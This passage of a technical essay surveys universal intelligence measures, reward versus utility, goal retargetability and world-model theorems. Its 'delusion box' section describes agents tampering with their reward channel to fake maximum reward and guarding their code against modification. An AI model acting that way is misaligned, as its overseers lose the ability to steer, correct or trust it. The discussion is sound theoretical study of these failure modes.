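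A reward signal that ranks outcomes correctly can still lead to the wrong choices when outcomes are uncertain. If death counts as a million times worse than a minor mistake, an agent that maximises expected reward will accept a one-in-two-million risk of death to avoid a certain minor mistake. Someone who puts avoiding death above everything else would refuse the risk however small it was, which breaks the continuity condition.

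Alexander also shows how large finite rewards can fail as a substitute for infinite ones. A red button always gives a reward of 1. A blue button gives an infinite reward on presses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and nothing otherwise. If a million replaces each infinite reward, the blue button eventually stops being worth pressing. After press 1,048,576, the next reward is another 1,048,576 presses away, and the same number of red presses would give more than a million. Larger and larger rewards would solve this, but Alexander objects that whoever sets them must already know the right actions.

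He suggests telling agents which outcomes are preferable instead of rewarding them, or using surreal numbers as rewards, since these include infinite and infinitely small quantities. He concludes that traditional reinforcement learning probably won't lead to artificial general intelligence. This conclusion goes further than the proof, which shows that real-number rewards misrepresent some goals. An agent that learned from real-number rewards might still understand such a goal if somebody explained it.

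### AIXI with a utility function

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter replace AIXI's total reward with a utility function that assigns a number to each complete history. The agent otherwise works as before but no longer needs rewards.

Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous, meaning that a long enough initial part of a history determines the utility to any desired precision. Continuity also allows the utility to be converted into rewards that Legg and Hutter would allow, which can't be negative. If utility ranges from 0 to 1, the environment can calculate after each step the lowest utility that the history could still end up with, and give the agent any increase in this minimum as a reward. The minimum never falls, because each step only rules out possibilities, so the rewards are never negative. By continuity,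 the minimum approaches the utility of the actual history, so the total reward approaches that utility minus the starting minimum. Apart from rounding to rational numbers, every computable utility function of this kind can therefore be built into an environment.

The rewards may come late, though. If the goal is to have a vase intact after ten rounds, the minimum stays at 0 until the last round, since the vase could still break. An agent that has to learn the goal from its rewards gets no help before then.

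Without a deadline, the goal "never break the vase" is not continuous, and non-negative rewards can't express it exactly. It doesn't matter when the vase breaks, so suppose every history in which it breaks has the same total reward. At any point before the vase breaks, the agent can't have received more than this total, since the vase might break next. So the agent's total is no higher if the vase never breaks. A negative reward for breaking the vase would solve the problem, but Legg and Hutter don't allow one.

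Wyeth and Hutter's own example of a discontinuous goal has the opposite problem. The agent can claim a prize once, and claiming it at time t gives a reward of 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but waiting forever gives nothing, so no policy is best. Legg and Hutter's framework still allows these rewards, and every policy has a value.

With general utility functions, it is also unclear what an unfinished history is worth, which matters because some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing percepts after a while. Wyeth and Hutter consider treating the end as the agent's death and giving the unfinished history its own utility. Alternatively, the agent could assume the worst continuation. If utility is the usual total of non-negative rewards, and zero is a possible reward, both approaches count only the reward collected so far. They can differ in the vase example,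 where the first approach could give full utility to a history that ends with the vase intact, while the second assumes the vase breaks in the next round.

### A lamp in a closed room

So far, utility has depended only on what the agent does and observes. Bowling and colleagues also consider a designer who observes more than the agent and bases the rewards on this extra information. Expressing the goal as rewards can then change the problem.

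Suppose the goal is to keep a lamp on in a closed room. The agent is outside with a switch and can't see the lamp. In half of all houses the lamp is on when the switch is up, and in the other half when the switch is down. The agent plays ten rounds and scores a tenth of a point for each round the lamp is on.

In the folded version, the environment rewards the agent after each successful round. The agent tries "up" first. If it gets a reward, it leaves the switch there, and otherwise it flips the switch. It loses at most one round and scores 0.95 on average. An agent that knows the goal but gets no rewards cannot find out how the switch works. Whatever it does, the lamp is on half the time, so the agent's average score is 0.50.

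If the environment also has an electricity meter that shows whether the lamp is on, the agent without rewards should go and read it. This takes three rounds, during which the agent can't touch the switch. The lamp is on for an average of 1.5 of those rounds and for all of the remaining seven, so the agent scores 0.85. The rewarded agent should stay where it is, because it can already tell from its first reward whether the lamp is on. The folded problem therefore tests whether an agent can learn from rewards, while the unfolded one tests whether it can find evidence about something it wants but can't see.

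In the earlier comparison with a separate goal system, folding kept the agent's value the same because the goal function used only the record the agent already had, so the rewards gave no new information to an agent that knew the goal. The lamp goal depends on a hidden fact, so rewarding it round by round reveals that fact. A tester can avoid this by giving the whole score after the last round, when the agent can no longer use the information. The tester can instead give the average from Hibbard's method, based on the probability that the lamp is on given what the agent has seen. Without the meter, that average is a twentieth of a point per round whatever the agent does. Either change brings the scores back to 0.50 without the meter and 0.85 with it, but an agent that has to learn the goal from rewards then gets little or no help.

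### What a goal says and what satisfies it

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, distinguish the description of a goal from what satisfies it. For example, "keep the lamp on" is a description, and a lit lamp satisfies it. They borrow the distinction from linguistics, where syntax is the form of an expression and semantics is its meaning. Their own example is a person who wants to eat out less. The goal of cooking at home more often leads to roughly the same behaviour, but it is easier to plan for, because she can choose one dish instead of thinking of all the restaurants to avoid.

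Abel and Ho count reward as part of the form of a goal. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and a reward function gets its meaning from the policies it ranks above others. Different reward functions can therefore express the same goal. For example, a runner training for a marathon could get a bonus each time she beats the previous day's time. That alone would encourage her to alternate between slow and fast days. If she also gets a matching penalty for slowing down, the bonuses and penalties cancel over such a cycle, and her original goal is unchanged. Such differences in form can change Υ. Halving every reward leaves the ranking of policies the same but halves the agent's value in that environment.

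In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent receives rewards that show how well its behaviour satisfies the goal, but it never sees the reward function. If two descriptions of a goal produce the same rewards in every history, no agent can tell from its rewards which one the designer meant.

Descriptions of goals matter for redirecting a system because people can combine and edit them. Somebody who already wants to run a marathon can understand "run the marathon without getting injured" at once and adjust her training. Abel and Ho use the example of a rat to show that combining learned behaviours doesn't achieve the same thing as combining goals. One route takes the rat to a small blue cheese and then a big yellow one, and another takes it to a small pink cheese and then the big one. Averaging the two routes may lead the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. To collect all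 three, it has to combine the goals and then plan a new route.

In the house with the lamp, an agent that learns from payments may know only that "up" earns a payment, without knowing that there is a lamp. If the owner now wants the lamp on only when the radio is off, she has to change the payments and let the agent discover the new pattern. An agent that understands the instruction and has read the meter already knows how to work the lamp and only needs to find out about the radio.

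## How does the measure score an agent with a goal of its own?

Some agents already have a goal that rewards won't change. Suppose a house has four ropes, one of which, chosen at random at the start, rings a bell. A planner called the bell-ringer wants only to hear the bell as often as possible. It pulls one rope in each of a hundred rounds. It tries the ropes in turn until it hears the bell and then keeps pulling that rope, so on average it misses 1.5 times and rings the bell 98.5 times. In a more complicated house, it would pick locks or mend the bell if it had to. Like every agent in the Legg–Hutter framework, it sees its rewards, but it doesn't want them.

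The bell-ringer's score depends on what the house rewards. If the house gives a reward of 0.01 for every ring, the bell-ringer earns 0.985, while an agent that pulls ropes at random earns 0.25. If the house gives 0.01 for every silent round instead, the bell-ringer earns 0.015 and the random agent earns 0.75. Both agents average 0.5 over the two rules because the bell-ringer's skill lowers its score under the second rule as much as it raises it under the first, as with the head-counter in the Two Coins Game. If the house rewards pulling one particular rope, picked without regard to the bell, both agents average 0.25.

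Reward can also help the bell-ringer reach its goal. For example, a house could keep the bell locked until the agent has collected a total reward of 0.2. The bell-ringer would then work for that reward as diligently as any reward-seeker, and lose interest in reward afterwards.

The tie at 0.5 assumes that the two payment rules have equal weight. If the description of "pay for rings" is one bit shorter than that of "pay for silence", it gets twice the weight, and the bell-ringer scores 0.66 to the random agent's 0.42. So the original measure scores an agent with its own goal roughly the same as an aimless one, with any difference depending on which rules happen to get more weight.

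### Pairing each environment with its opposite

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, found conditions that remove this luck. They let rewards range from −1 to 1, so that an environment can punish as well as reward. They keep only the computable environments in which every agent has an expected total between −1 and 1. (Some environments have no total at all, for example if the reward alternates between 1 and −1 forever.)

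Every environment μ now has a twin, μ′, which reverses the sign of every reward. If later events in μ depend on earlier rewards, later events in μ′ depend in the same way on the reversed rewards. For example, if a house unlocks the bell after a total reward of 0.2, its twin unlocks the bell after a total of −0.2.

The other condition is that the reference machine must give each environment and its twin the same complexity, K(μ) = K(μ′). Alexander and Hutter show how to build such a machine from any ordinary one. Every program begins with one of two keywords, POS or NEG. After POS, the machine runs the rest of the program as usual. After NEG, it reverses the signs of the rewards in the history before the program reads it, and of the rewards the program outputs. Changing the keyword turns a program for μ into an equally long program for μ′. Legg and Veness's AIQ test used the first bit of each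 program for the same purpose.

Since the twins have equal weight, the score can count them together:

Υ(π) = ½ Σ 2^(−K(μ)) [V(π, μ) + V(π, μ′)].

Suppose π ignores rewards, so that its actions depend only on past observations and actions. It then acts the same way in μ and μ′, so each run in μ is as likely as the run in μ′ with the same observations and actions but rewards of opposite sign. Therefore V(π, μ′) = −V(π, μ), every bracket is zero, and Υ(π) is zero.

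The table shows one pair of twins, with the bell rope again chosen at random. The reward-learner tries each rope once and then stays with one that gave the highest reward. Its confused double treats every reward as a punishment and vice versa.

| Agent | Each ring earns 0.01 | Each ring costs 0.01 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-ringer | 0.985 | −0.985 | 0 |
| Random agent | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Always pulls rope 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
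| Reward-learner | 0.97 | −0.01 | 0.96 |
| Confused double | 0.01 | −0.97 | −0.96 |

Alexander and Hutter illustrate their result with an agent that blindly repeats one action. Its losses in the twin environment cancel any reward it earns by luck in the original. The same cancellation applies to skill. Deep Blue has no input for rewards, so on a symmetric machine its universal intelligence is zero, the same as that of a program that always makes the first legal move on its list.

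The proof also covers some agents that pay attention to rewards. It requires only that the agent would behave the same if the sign of every reward in its history were reversed. If the bell-ringer starts with no opinion about whether rewards or punishments unlock bells, it will collect 0.2 in one house and −0.2 in the twin, and these also cancel. A bell-ringer that assumed from the start that rewards are useful, as people assume about money, could score above zero.

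### Steering by reward

A positive score on a symmetric machine therefore shows that reversing the rewards would change the agent's behaviour somewhere. The theorem also shows how much of the score depends on this. Write π′ for the confused double of π. Because the double does in μ what π does in the twin, but with the signs reversed, V(π, μ′) = −V(π′, μ), and the formula becomes

Υ(π) = ½ Σ 2^(−K(μ)) [V(π, μ) − V(π′, μ)].

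The whole score comes from the difference between treating rewards as rewards and treating them as punishments. To score highly on Υ, an agent therefore needs one kind of retargetability, which is to let rewards steer it over a large share of the weighted environments.

But this is only one way to redirect a system. Imagine a robot that ignores rewards and pulls whichever rope a voice names. Its owner can give it a new goal with a single word. But for every environment where pulling the named rope is rewarded, there is a twin where pulling it is punished. The rewards and punishments cancel, so the obedient robot scores zero, just like the stubborn bell-ringer.

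For a practical test, you could reasonably object that nobody wants to test obedience in a world that punishes it. Goertzel's measure lets the tester give such worlds less weight. Alexander and Hutter want a measure without that bias, and they consider even the convention that positive numbers are good to be arbitrary. They don't claim that their symmetry determines the choice of reference machine, since many different machines have it.

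The confused double scores −0.96 in the table, yet its owner could get everything the reward-learner offers by reversing the signs on the wire. Similarly, someone who answers every question wrong on a true-or-false test probably knows the answers. Alexander and Hutter therefore consider taking the absolute value of Υ, which would measure how consistently an agent drives rewards to either extreme. They regard Υ as a valid measure of performance and its absolute value as a valid measure of this more general ability. The absolute value is a better guide to how steerable an agent is, although on some symmetric machines no algorithm can work out from an agent's program which way to connect the wire. Taking the absolute value doesn't change the bell-ringer's score of zero.

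### Scoring an agent by its own utility function

A measure that credits the bell-ringer's skill has to refer to what the bell-ringer wants. In the forum post *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, Alex Altair suggested replacing rewards with utility functions. He wanted to measure an agent's intelligence without knowing its utility function, "perhaps" by averaging over utility functions and giving simple ones more weight.

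Taken literally, this average brings back the no-free-lunch tie. If utilities range from 0 to 1, every utility function u has an opposite, 1 − u, and a policy's expected values for the two add up to 1. With equal weights, every policy therefore averages exactly one half. Simplicity weights can change this only slightly for each pair, since a program for 1 − u needs just one more step than a program for u. Without rewards, every agent is in the bell-ringer's position, because it can't find out which utility function will count. A commenter on the post pointed to Goertzel's measure, which avoids the tie because its agents receive their goals.

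The other obvious approach, scoring each agent by its own utility function alone, would favour agents that simply have high utility values. An agent that assigns the value 1 to every possible history would get the top score in every world without doing anything. For this reason, Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, defines the Legg–Hutter measure only for agents whose utility is the reward from the environment.

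Requiring utilities to stay between 0 and 1 doesn't solve this, as the contented agent already meets the requirement. Utilities also have no natural scale. As *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explains, multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant leaves all of an agent's choices the same, so a measure that changes as a result is suspect. Scoring all agents by the same reward avoids both problems, but an agent with another goal then gets no credit for achieving it.

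#### Kosoy's formula

Vanessa Kosoy's approach keeps the agent's own utility function but asks how hard its success was to achieve. It builds on an idea described in *Mathematical measures of optimization power*, which measures an outcome by how unlikely a random selection would be to produce one at least as good. Kosoy applies this to policies. For a policy π and a utility function U,

g(π | U) = −log₂ Pr[U(σ) ≥ U(π)],

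where σ is a policy drawn at random from some baseline mixture, and U(π) is the expected utility of following π. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well, g is 10 bits.

Suppose the house lasts ten rounds and rope 1 rings the bell. A baseline that picks every pull at random has a 1 in 4¹⁰ chance, about one in a million, of ringing the bell all ten times. If the bell-ringer knows the rope, its g is therefore 20 bits. One miss would lower it to about 15 bits. If it only wanted to hear the bell at least once, 94 percent of random policies would satisfy it too, and its g would be less than a tenth of a bit. The contented agent gets 0, because every policy does equally well. Rescaling the utilities does not change g, because the formula uses only their order.

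In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel state the formula for losses instead of utilities, which reverses the sign in the comparison. Their version scores a program as part of a universe that runs it, without assuming a sharp line between agent and environment. It also allows hypotheses that leave some probabilities open. They propose a baseline that favours simple policies, so a simple but successful policy, such as always pulling rope 1, comes up often and earns few bits. *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing* defends such a baseline on the grounds that goals that need a more complex policy then require more optimisation power.

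In the house where rope 1 rings the bell, the bell-ringer and the agent that always pulls rope 1 behave identically, so they have the same g there. But Kosoy and Appel evaluate policies over a range of hypotheses about the world. If the bell may hang on any rope, the agent that always pulls rope 1 rings it in only a quarter of the houses, while the bell-ringer finds it in all of them. g can then measure the range of environments in which an agent achieves a fixed goal, an ability that a symmetric Υ cancels out.

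#### Finding out what an agent wants

The formula requires a utility function, and almost any behaviour scores highly under a suitable one. An irregular list of ten pulls scores 20 bits for the goal "follow exactly this list". *PreDCA*, a forum post that explains Kosoy's alignment proposal of the same name, therefore subtracts the complexity of the utility function, K(U), from g. Describing the list takes about 20 bits, so the subtraction leaves little or nothing. If "ring the bell" takes 8 bits, the bell-ringer's score falls only from 20 bits to 12. The post gives the example of a table, which does extremely well if the goal is to be exactly that table, but that utility function is extremely complex.

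This comes closer to what Altair wanted, because a tester can compare utility functions and find the ones that best explain the agent's behaviour. Averaging g instead of raw utility also avoids the tie, because g never goes below zero and so failure at one goal doesn't cancel success at the other. In the ten-round house, the bell-ringer scores 20 bits for "as many rings as possible" and 0 for "as few as possible", while an agent that picks its pulls at random scores about 1 bit for each.

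*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) also starts from behaviour. It treats a decision as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that assuming the agent is optimising that function predicts the decision well. The hypothesis that the bell-ringer wants to hear the bell predicts almost every pull, while no such hypothesis predicts the random agent's pulls. An agent can score highly on a very easy task, so the score doesn't measure ability.

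None of these numbers measures retargetability by itself. The bell-ringer would score 20 bits whether its goal was a line of text that anyone could edit or something spread through its whole design. Its 0 bits for silence show that it doesn't pursue silence now, but not whether it could. A tester would have to try to redirect it, by payment, instruction or editing, and then calculate g again for the new goal. Random pulls keep the house silent for all ten rounds about 6 percent of the time, so the highest possible score for silence is about 4 bits. If the redirected system reaches that score, the attempt worked. The prediction test could separately check whether the system had taken up the new goal but was bad at it. Measuring how hard the change was to make would require a separate measure.

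### The delusion box

An owner can redirect an agent with rewards only as long as the rewards follow the owner's goal. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied what happens when the agent can reach the mechanism that delivers its rewards. According to *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had argued earlier that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment and a delusion box. Everything the inner environment sends to the agent, including rewards, passes through the box. In each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box to run. At first the box passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace every reward with 1, the maximum.

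A reward-seeking agent will do this once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and let r be the average reward it expects if it has a box and leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if the agent assumes that honest work would earn the maximum reward in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore the better choice whenever P exceeds 1/(2 − r). This threshold is two thirds when r is 0.5 and about 91 percent when r is 0.9.

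In the bell house, the owner may want rings and pay for them, but an agent with a delusion box can collect the full 0.01 in every round without touching the right rope. Υ gives the agent full credit because an environment in Legg and Hutter's sense includes the box, and value counts the rewards that reach the agent. If the owner then switches to paying for silence, the agent has no reason to change anything. The owner can no longer steer the agent, although rewards still do, in the sense that it would reprogram the box if their signs were reversed. Legg and Hutter's separate goal system would have the same weakness if the agent could tamper with the system's signal.

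An agent with its own goal isn't necessarily safer. Ring and Orseau compare four agents with the same planning method and the same way of learning about the world:

- The reinforcement-learning agent wants rewards.
- The goal-seeking agent wants its observations to meet some condition, the sooner the better.
- The prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its next observation correctly.
- The knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as possible.

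Only the knowledge-seeker avoids constant use of the box, because faked observations teach it nothing about the world outside. The goal-seeker programs the box to show it the shortest series of observations that meets its condition. If the bell-ringer's goal is to hear a bell, the box can meet it by playing a recording. The reinforcement-learning agent can fake its reward and leave its other observations alone, but the goal-seeker and the predictor have to fake the observations themselves, so they can no longer see the world outside.

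Editing the agent may not help the owner either. In a further version, the environment can read and rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau argue that an optimal reward-seeker with a delusion box then behaves like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code unchanged. The box already guarantees it maximum reward, so a change to its code could reduce that reward but never increase it. Their argument covers only the special case where the sole alternative program is a simpleton that sets its own reward to 0.

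Hibbard's answer, summarised in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, is to define utility on the agent's model of the environment instead of on its inputs. Similarly, *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* defines utility on the program that runs the world, together with the agent's actions. A bell-ringer with this design counts the rings that have happened according to its model, in which a recording isn't a bell. The model has to be accurate. In Hibbard's example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. This design protects the goal from tampering by moving it out of the reward signal, so the owner can no longer change the goal simply by changing the rewards.

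### Can intelligence be separated from goals at all?

All these measures assume that a goal is separate from the ability to pursue it. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, rejects this assumption. He describes success as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the hardware that turns it into behaviour, and f₃ is the environment, which includes the person who decides whether the system has succeeded. Changing f₂ or f₃ can turn success into failure, so he considers claims about success based on f₁ alone pointless. He calls the idea of a software mind "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind and body, and counts Legg and Hutter's measure as an example.

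Bennett favours an alternative in which the purpose of a system is what it does. A system's body already implies certain goals, and the body, environment and goals together make up a task. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete all the same tasks and more. On this view, the bell-ringer's purpose is to ring bells, and a score of zero shows only that someone judged it by a different purpose.

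Much of this is right, and Leike and Hutter proved that Υ depends on the machine that interprets the programs. But one can object to scoring software by itself without objecting to distinguishing goals from abilities. Kosoy and Appel put the agent's program inside the universe and still keep an explicit loss function. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) likewise proposes a measure for an agent that its environment computes and can modify, so a measure of intelligence doesn't need to place the agent outside its environment.

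Bennett's notation can also express the distinction. When the owner of the bell house decides that she wants silence, she changes only f₃, and the software, the hardware and the wiring of the ropes stay the same. Retargetability then depends on how much of f₁ somebody has to change to make f₃(f₂(f₁)) a success again. Bennett's definition of adaptability relies on such comparisons, because it counts the tasks that one system can complete, and those tasks can differ in their goals.

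Bennett's ordering has an advantage over Υ. In the grid of sixteen environments, an agent that achieves four goals in one world got the same Υ total as an agent that achieves one goal in four worlds. Neither completes all of the other's tasks, so Bennett's definition leaves them unranked rather than treating them as equal.

The claim that a system's purpose is what it does has more trouble with mistakes. The bell-ringer pulls up to three wrong ropes before it finds the right one, and read literally, the claim makes those pulls part of its purpose. It is more natural to say that the bell-ringer was trying to ring the bell, and Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* offers a way to test that description. An observer uses some of the evidence to infer what a mind prefers, uses those preferences to infer how powerful it is, and then predicts what will happen next. The predictions have to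 improve enough to justify the added complexity of assuming a mind. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, because assuming it wants to land heads adds no predictions to the assumption that it always does. The bell-ringer passes if somebody keeps rewiring the ropes, because its pulls change each time and the bell keeps ringing.

Systems may differ in whether a goal can be *changed* separately. The separation is exact in Ring and Orseau's four agents because they differ only in what they value and how they weigh the future, but these agents are idealised and nobody could run them. If a system's goal is spread through its body and habits, changing the goal might mean rebuilding nearly everything, in which case Bennett's description would fit it well.

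## Does breadth over goals demand the same knowledge as breadth over environments?

An agent that pursues many goals in one world has to know something about that world, and so does an agent that pursues one goal while the world changes. If both needed the same knowledge, an agent with one kind of breadth would already have much of what it needs for the other. Two theorems from Google DeepMind allow a comparison. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the dynamics fixed and varies the goals, while *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) keeps the goal fixed and varies the world.

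### Many goals in one world

Richens and colleagues describe a world by a finite list of states and a set of fixed transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. The agent always sees the current state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other.

The simplest goals name some states or actions and a time, which can be "now", "next" or "eventually". A tester can form composite goals by chaining these simple goals into sequences and joining sequences with "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine, or else find an engineer and then report the fault. The depth of a composite goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

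The agent receives the goal as an input, may use its whole history, and never randomises. For every goal up to a maximum depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 40 percent of the time.

The theorem is that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch how it responds can work out the transition probabilities. If p is the true probability of some transition and p̂ is the estimate, then

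|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof relies on finding the point where the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose a rope rings a bell on 70 percent of pulls, and the agent has to pull it ten times. Before pulling, the agent presses either a red button, to succeed if the bell rings at most k times, or a green button, to succeed if it rings more than k times. The agent can't change how likely each pull is to ring the bell, so a good agent presses the button for the likelier result.

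| k | At most k rings | More than k rings | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | green |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | green |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | red |

The agent's preference switches at k = 7. If the agent is perfect, the tester can infer that the rope works between about 64 and 74 percent of the time. With a hundred pulls, the switch comes at k = 70, and the range narrows to between 69.4 and 70.4 percent.

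The switch point is less precise for an imperfect agent. With a failure rate of δ = 0.5, the agent could switch only at 6, 7 or 8. A goal with ten pulls has depth 21, because the button takes one step and each pull takes two (pulling the rope and getting the required result). At that depth, the general bound on the error is 0.145 for a perfect agent and 0.205 for an agent with δ = 0.5. These bounds are looser than the ranges in the example because they must hold for every world of this kind.

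For any failure rate δ below 1, the bound shrinks as the goals get deeper, so even a poor agent needs accurate knowledge if it maintains its success rate on deep enough goals. For example, an agent that achieves only a hundredth of the best possible success rate on goals up to a depth of about 16,800 must encode the rope's probability to within 0.05.

By contrast, a bell-ringer that only wants to hear the bell pulls this rope ten times if it is the best one in the house, whether it works 70 percent of the time or 20 percent. The bell-ringer doesn't need to know that probability, and we can't infer it from the bell-ringer's behaviour.

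Richens and colleagues compare their result with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goal from its behaviour. To determine the agent's reward function completely, an observer has to know its best behaviour in several environments. In their own result, the observer has to know the agent's behaviour for several goals to determine the environment.

### Depth matters more than the number of goals

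For each transition, the proof needs only about as many goals as there are trials, rather than every goal up to depth n. But these goals are elaborate. For example, "at most seven rings in ten pulls" joins 968 sequences of rings and silences with "or".

Richens and colleagues also give a simpler method, with weaker error bounds, in which the agent chooses between two plain sequences. For the bell rope, these could be ten rings in a row and k silences in a row. Ten rings have a probability of 2.8 percent, two silences 9 percent, and three silences 2.7 percent, so a perfect agent chooses the silences when k is 2 and the rings when k is 3. The method takes the halfway point, k = 2.5, and solves p¹⁰ = (1 − p)^2.5, which gives an estimate of 0.72 for p.

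*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that goals with only two alternatives are enough for an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to log n / n. The number of goals the agent must handle then grows exponentially with depth, whereas the number of all composite goals grows doubly exponentially. It also extends the theorem to worlds the agent only partly observes and to agents that randomise.

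For agents that randomise, the conclusion holds only if the failure rate is below one half. In the bell rope example, an agent that tosses a coin to choose a button succeeds exactly half the time for every k, because the two results cover all possibilities. The best possible chance of success is at most 1, so this agent always achieves at least half of it. It therefore achieves a failure rate of 0.5 on these goals without knowing anything about the rope's reliability. Below one half, randomising makes the estimate worse, but the agent still needs knowledge of the environment. With a hundred pulls and δ = 0.2, the bound for the rope is about 0.08 if the agent may randomise and 0.05 if it may not.

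Depth is essential. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues consider agents that pursue only immediate goals, which the next state must satisfy. They prove that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability. For example, an agent might pull the left rope when it wants a ring now and the right rope when it wants silence now. This is the best policy whether the left rope works 70 percent of the time and the right one 20 percent, or the figures are 90 and 10. It is also a best policy if the two ropes work equally often, however often that is, because then it doesn't matter which one the agent pulls.

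Such an agent needs only a list of the best action for each state and goal. Because the list can be very long, the agent's goal breadth can be very large. In the game with sixteen doors, an agent that knew its goal achieved four bits of goal breadth in a single attempt, and otherwise needed to know only which action opens which door. A count of achievable goals is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent understands its world unless it also accounts for how long the goals are.

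### One goal in many worlds

Richens and Everitt describe the world with a causal model, which consists of a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and the probability of each variable's value given its direct causes. Unlike a table of correlations, a causal model can predict what happens when someone interferes with the variables as well as when nobody does.

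The world changes through local interventions, each of which alters a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable. An intervention might fix a coin on tails, turn it over, or move an object one metre to the left. Interventions can also be mixed, such as fixing the coin on tails with 30 percent probability and otherwise leaving it alone.

The theorem rests on two main assumptions:

- The agent's decision must not alter the parts of the world that its utility depends on. The player in the Two Coins Game meets this condition, because her guess has no effect on the coins. The bell-ringer does not.
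- The best policy must differ between at least two possible versions of the world. Otherwise, the agent could do perfectly in all of them without knowing which one it was in.

The guarantee requires the agent's regret to be at most δ in every shifted world. Regret is the gap between the agent's expected utility and the best possible. The failure rate in the first theorem limits a ratio instead of this difference.

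If the agent's regret is zero, a tester who knows the utility function can recover the complete causal model of everything that directly or indirectly affects the utility, including variables the agent can't observe. The tester does this using only the agent's policies under all mixtures of local interventions. If the regret is small but not zero, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the tester may miss some weak causal links. The result also has rare exceptions. For example, a variable might change how widely outcomes vary without changing their average, in which case it never affects the best decision.

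This proof also uses the point at which the agent switches its choice. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, and the agent gets a point for guessing correctly. Before anyone looks, the banker turns the coin to tails with probability q, which the agent knows. The chance of heads is now 0.7 × (1 − q). The best guess changes from heads to tails when this chance reaches one half, at q = 2/7, or about 0.29. From this switch, the tester can calculate the original chance of heads as 0.5 / (1 − 2/7) = 0.7. An agent with a regret of up to 0.1 may switch anywhere between q = 0.21 and q = 0.36, so the tester's estimate may fall between 0.64 and 0.78.

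The agent in this example has had the same goal throughout. An agent with a fixed goal can remain ignorant of the probabilities only while the world stays the same.

Richens and Everitt also prove a converse: an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy for any utility function that depends on the variables in the model, under any shift of this kind. They expected the main theorem to extend to tasks in which the agent's actions change the world, because the first assumption is mostly there to simplify the proofs. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites later work that makes this extension.

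### Which breadth requires more knowledge?

| | Richens and colleagues | Richens and Everitt |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | the dynamics | the utility function |
| What varies | the goal, up to depth n | the world, through local interventions |
| What the agent receives | the goal and the current state | the shift and some of the world's variables |
| What the agent must know | how likely each action is to lead to each next state | how the variables that affect its utility cause one another |
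| What it need not know | which of two simultaneous events causes the other | anything that doesn't affect its utility |

Richens and colleagues conclude that breadth over environments requires strictly more knowledge than breadth over goals. Their argument concerns simultaneous events. Suppose a house has a lamp and a buzzer. Pressing a button turns both on 70 percent of the time and leaves both off otherwise, and the agent cannot operate either one alone. The button might power the lamp, whose light sets off the buzzer, or it might power the buzzer, whose vibration switches on the lamp.

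The transition probabilities are the same in both houses. An agent that knows them can plan perfectly for "lamp on three times in a row" or any other composite goal, without knowing whether the lamp drives the buzzer or the buzzer drives the lamp. But if somebody removes the bulb, the buzzer stops working in the first house, where the lamp drives it, and keeps working in the second. An agent that has to predict the buzzer after any such change must know which house it is in.

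This argument is sound for the lamp and the buzzer, but "strictly more" needs qualifying. The second theorem covers only what affects the fixed utility. If the garden gate has no effect on the buzzer, an agent that only predicts the buzzer can cope with every possible change to the house without knowing anything about the gate, so it would lack the knowledge for a goal about the gate. The first theorem also covers the gate, since composite goals can involve any state. So knowledge of the second kind contains knowledge of the first kind only where everything relevant to the new goals also affects the old one.

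Both theorems also assume very wide ranges. The second requires the agent to handle every mixture of local interventions on every variable, including changes nobody would ever make. An agent that copes with only a few changes, as the payout-watcher and the head-counter do with their two kinds of coins, may need very little causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of shifts would still reveal some of the causal model.

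The more important limit for retargetability is that an agent can have knowledge in its behaviour without being able to use it for a new purpose. A patient outsider could reconstruct the relevant part of the house from the buzzer-predictor's guesses, then calculate the best way to predict the lamp. The buzzer-predictor itself would go on predicting the buzzer, because it has no input for a different goal. Richens and colleagues make a similar reservation about their own theorem, which proves that the agent's policy encodes a model of the world but not that the agent plans with it.

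Breadth over environments can thus give an agent the information it would need to pursue a new goal, but it doesn't give the agent's owner a way to assign that goal. An owner can assign goals to a goal-conditioned agent, and if the agent reliably achieves deep goals, the first theorem guarantees that it has the information too.

### Agents that have to find out

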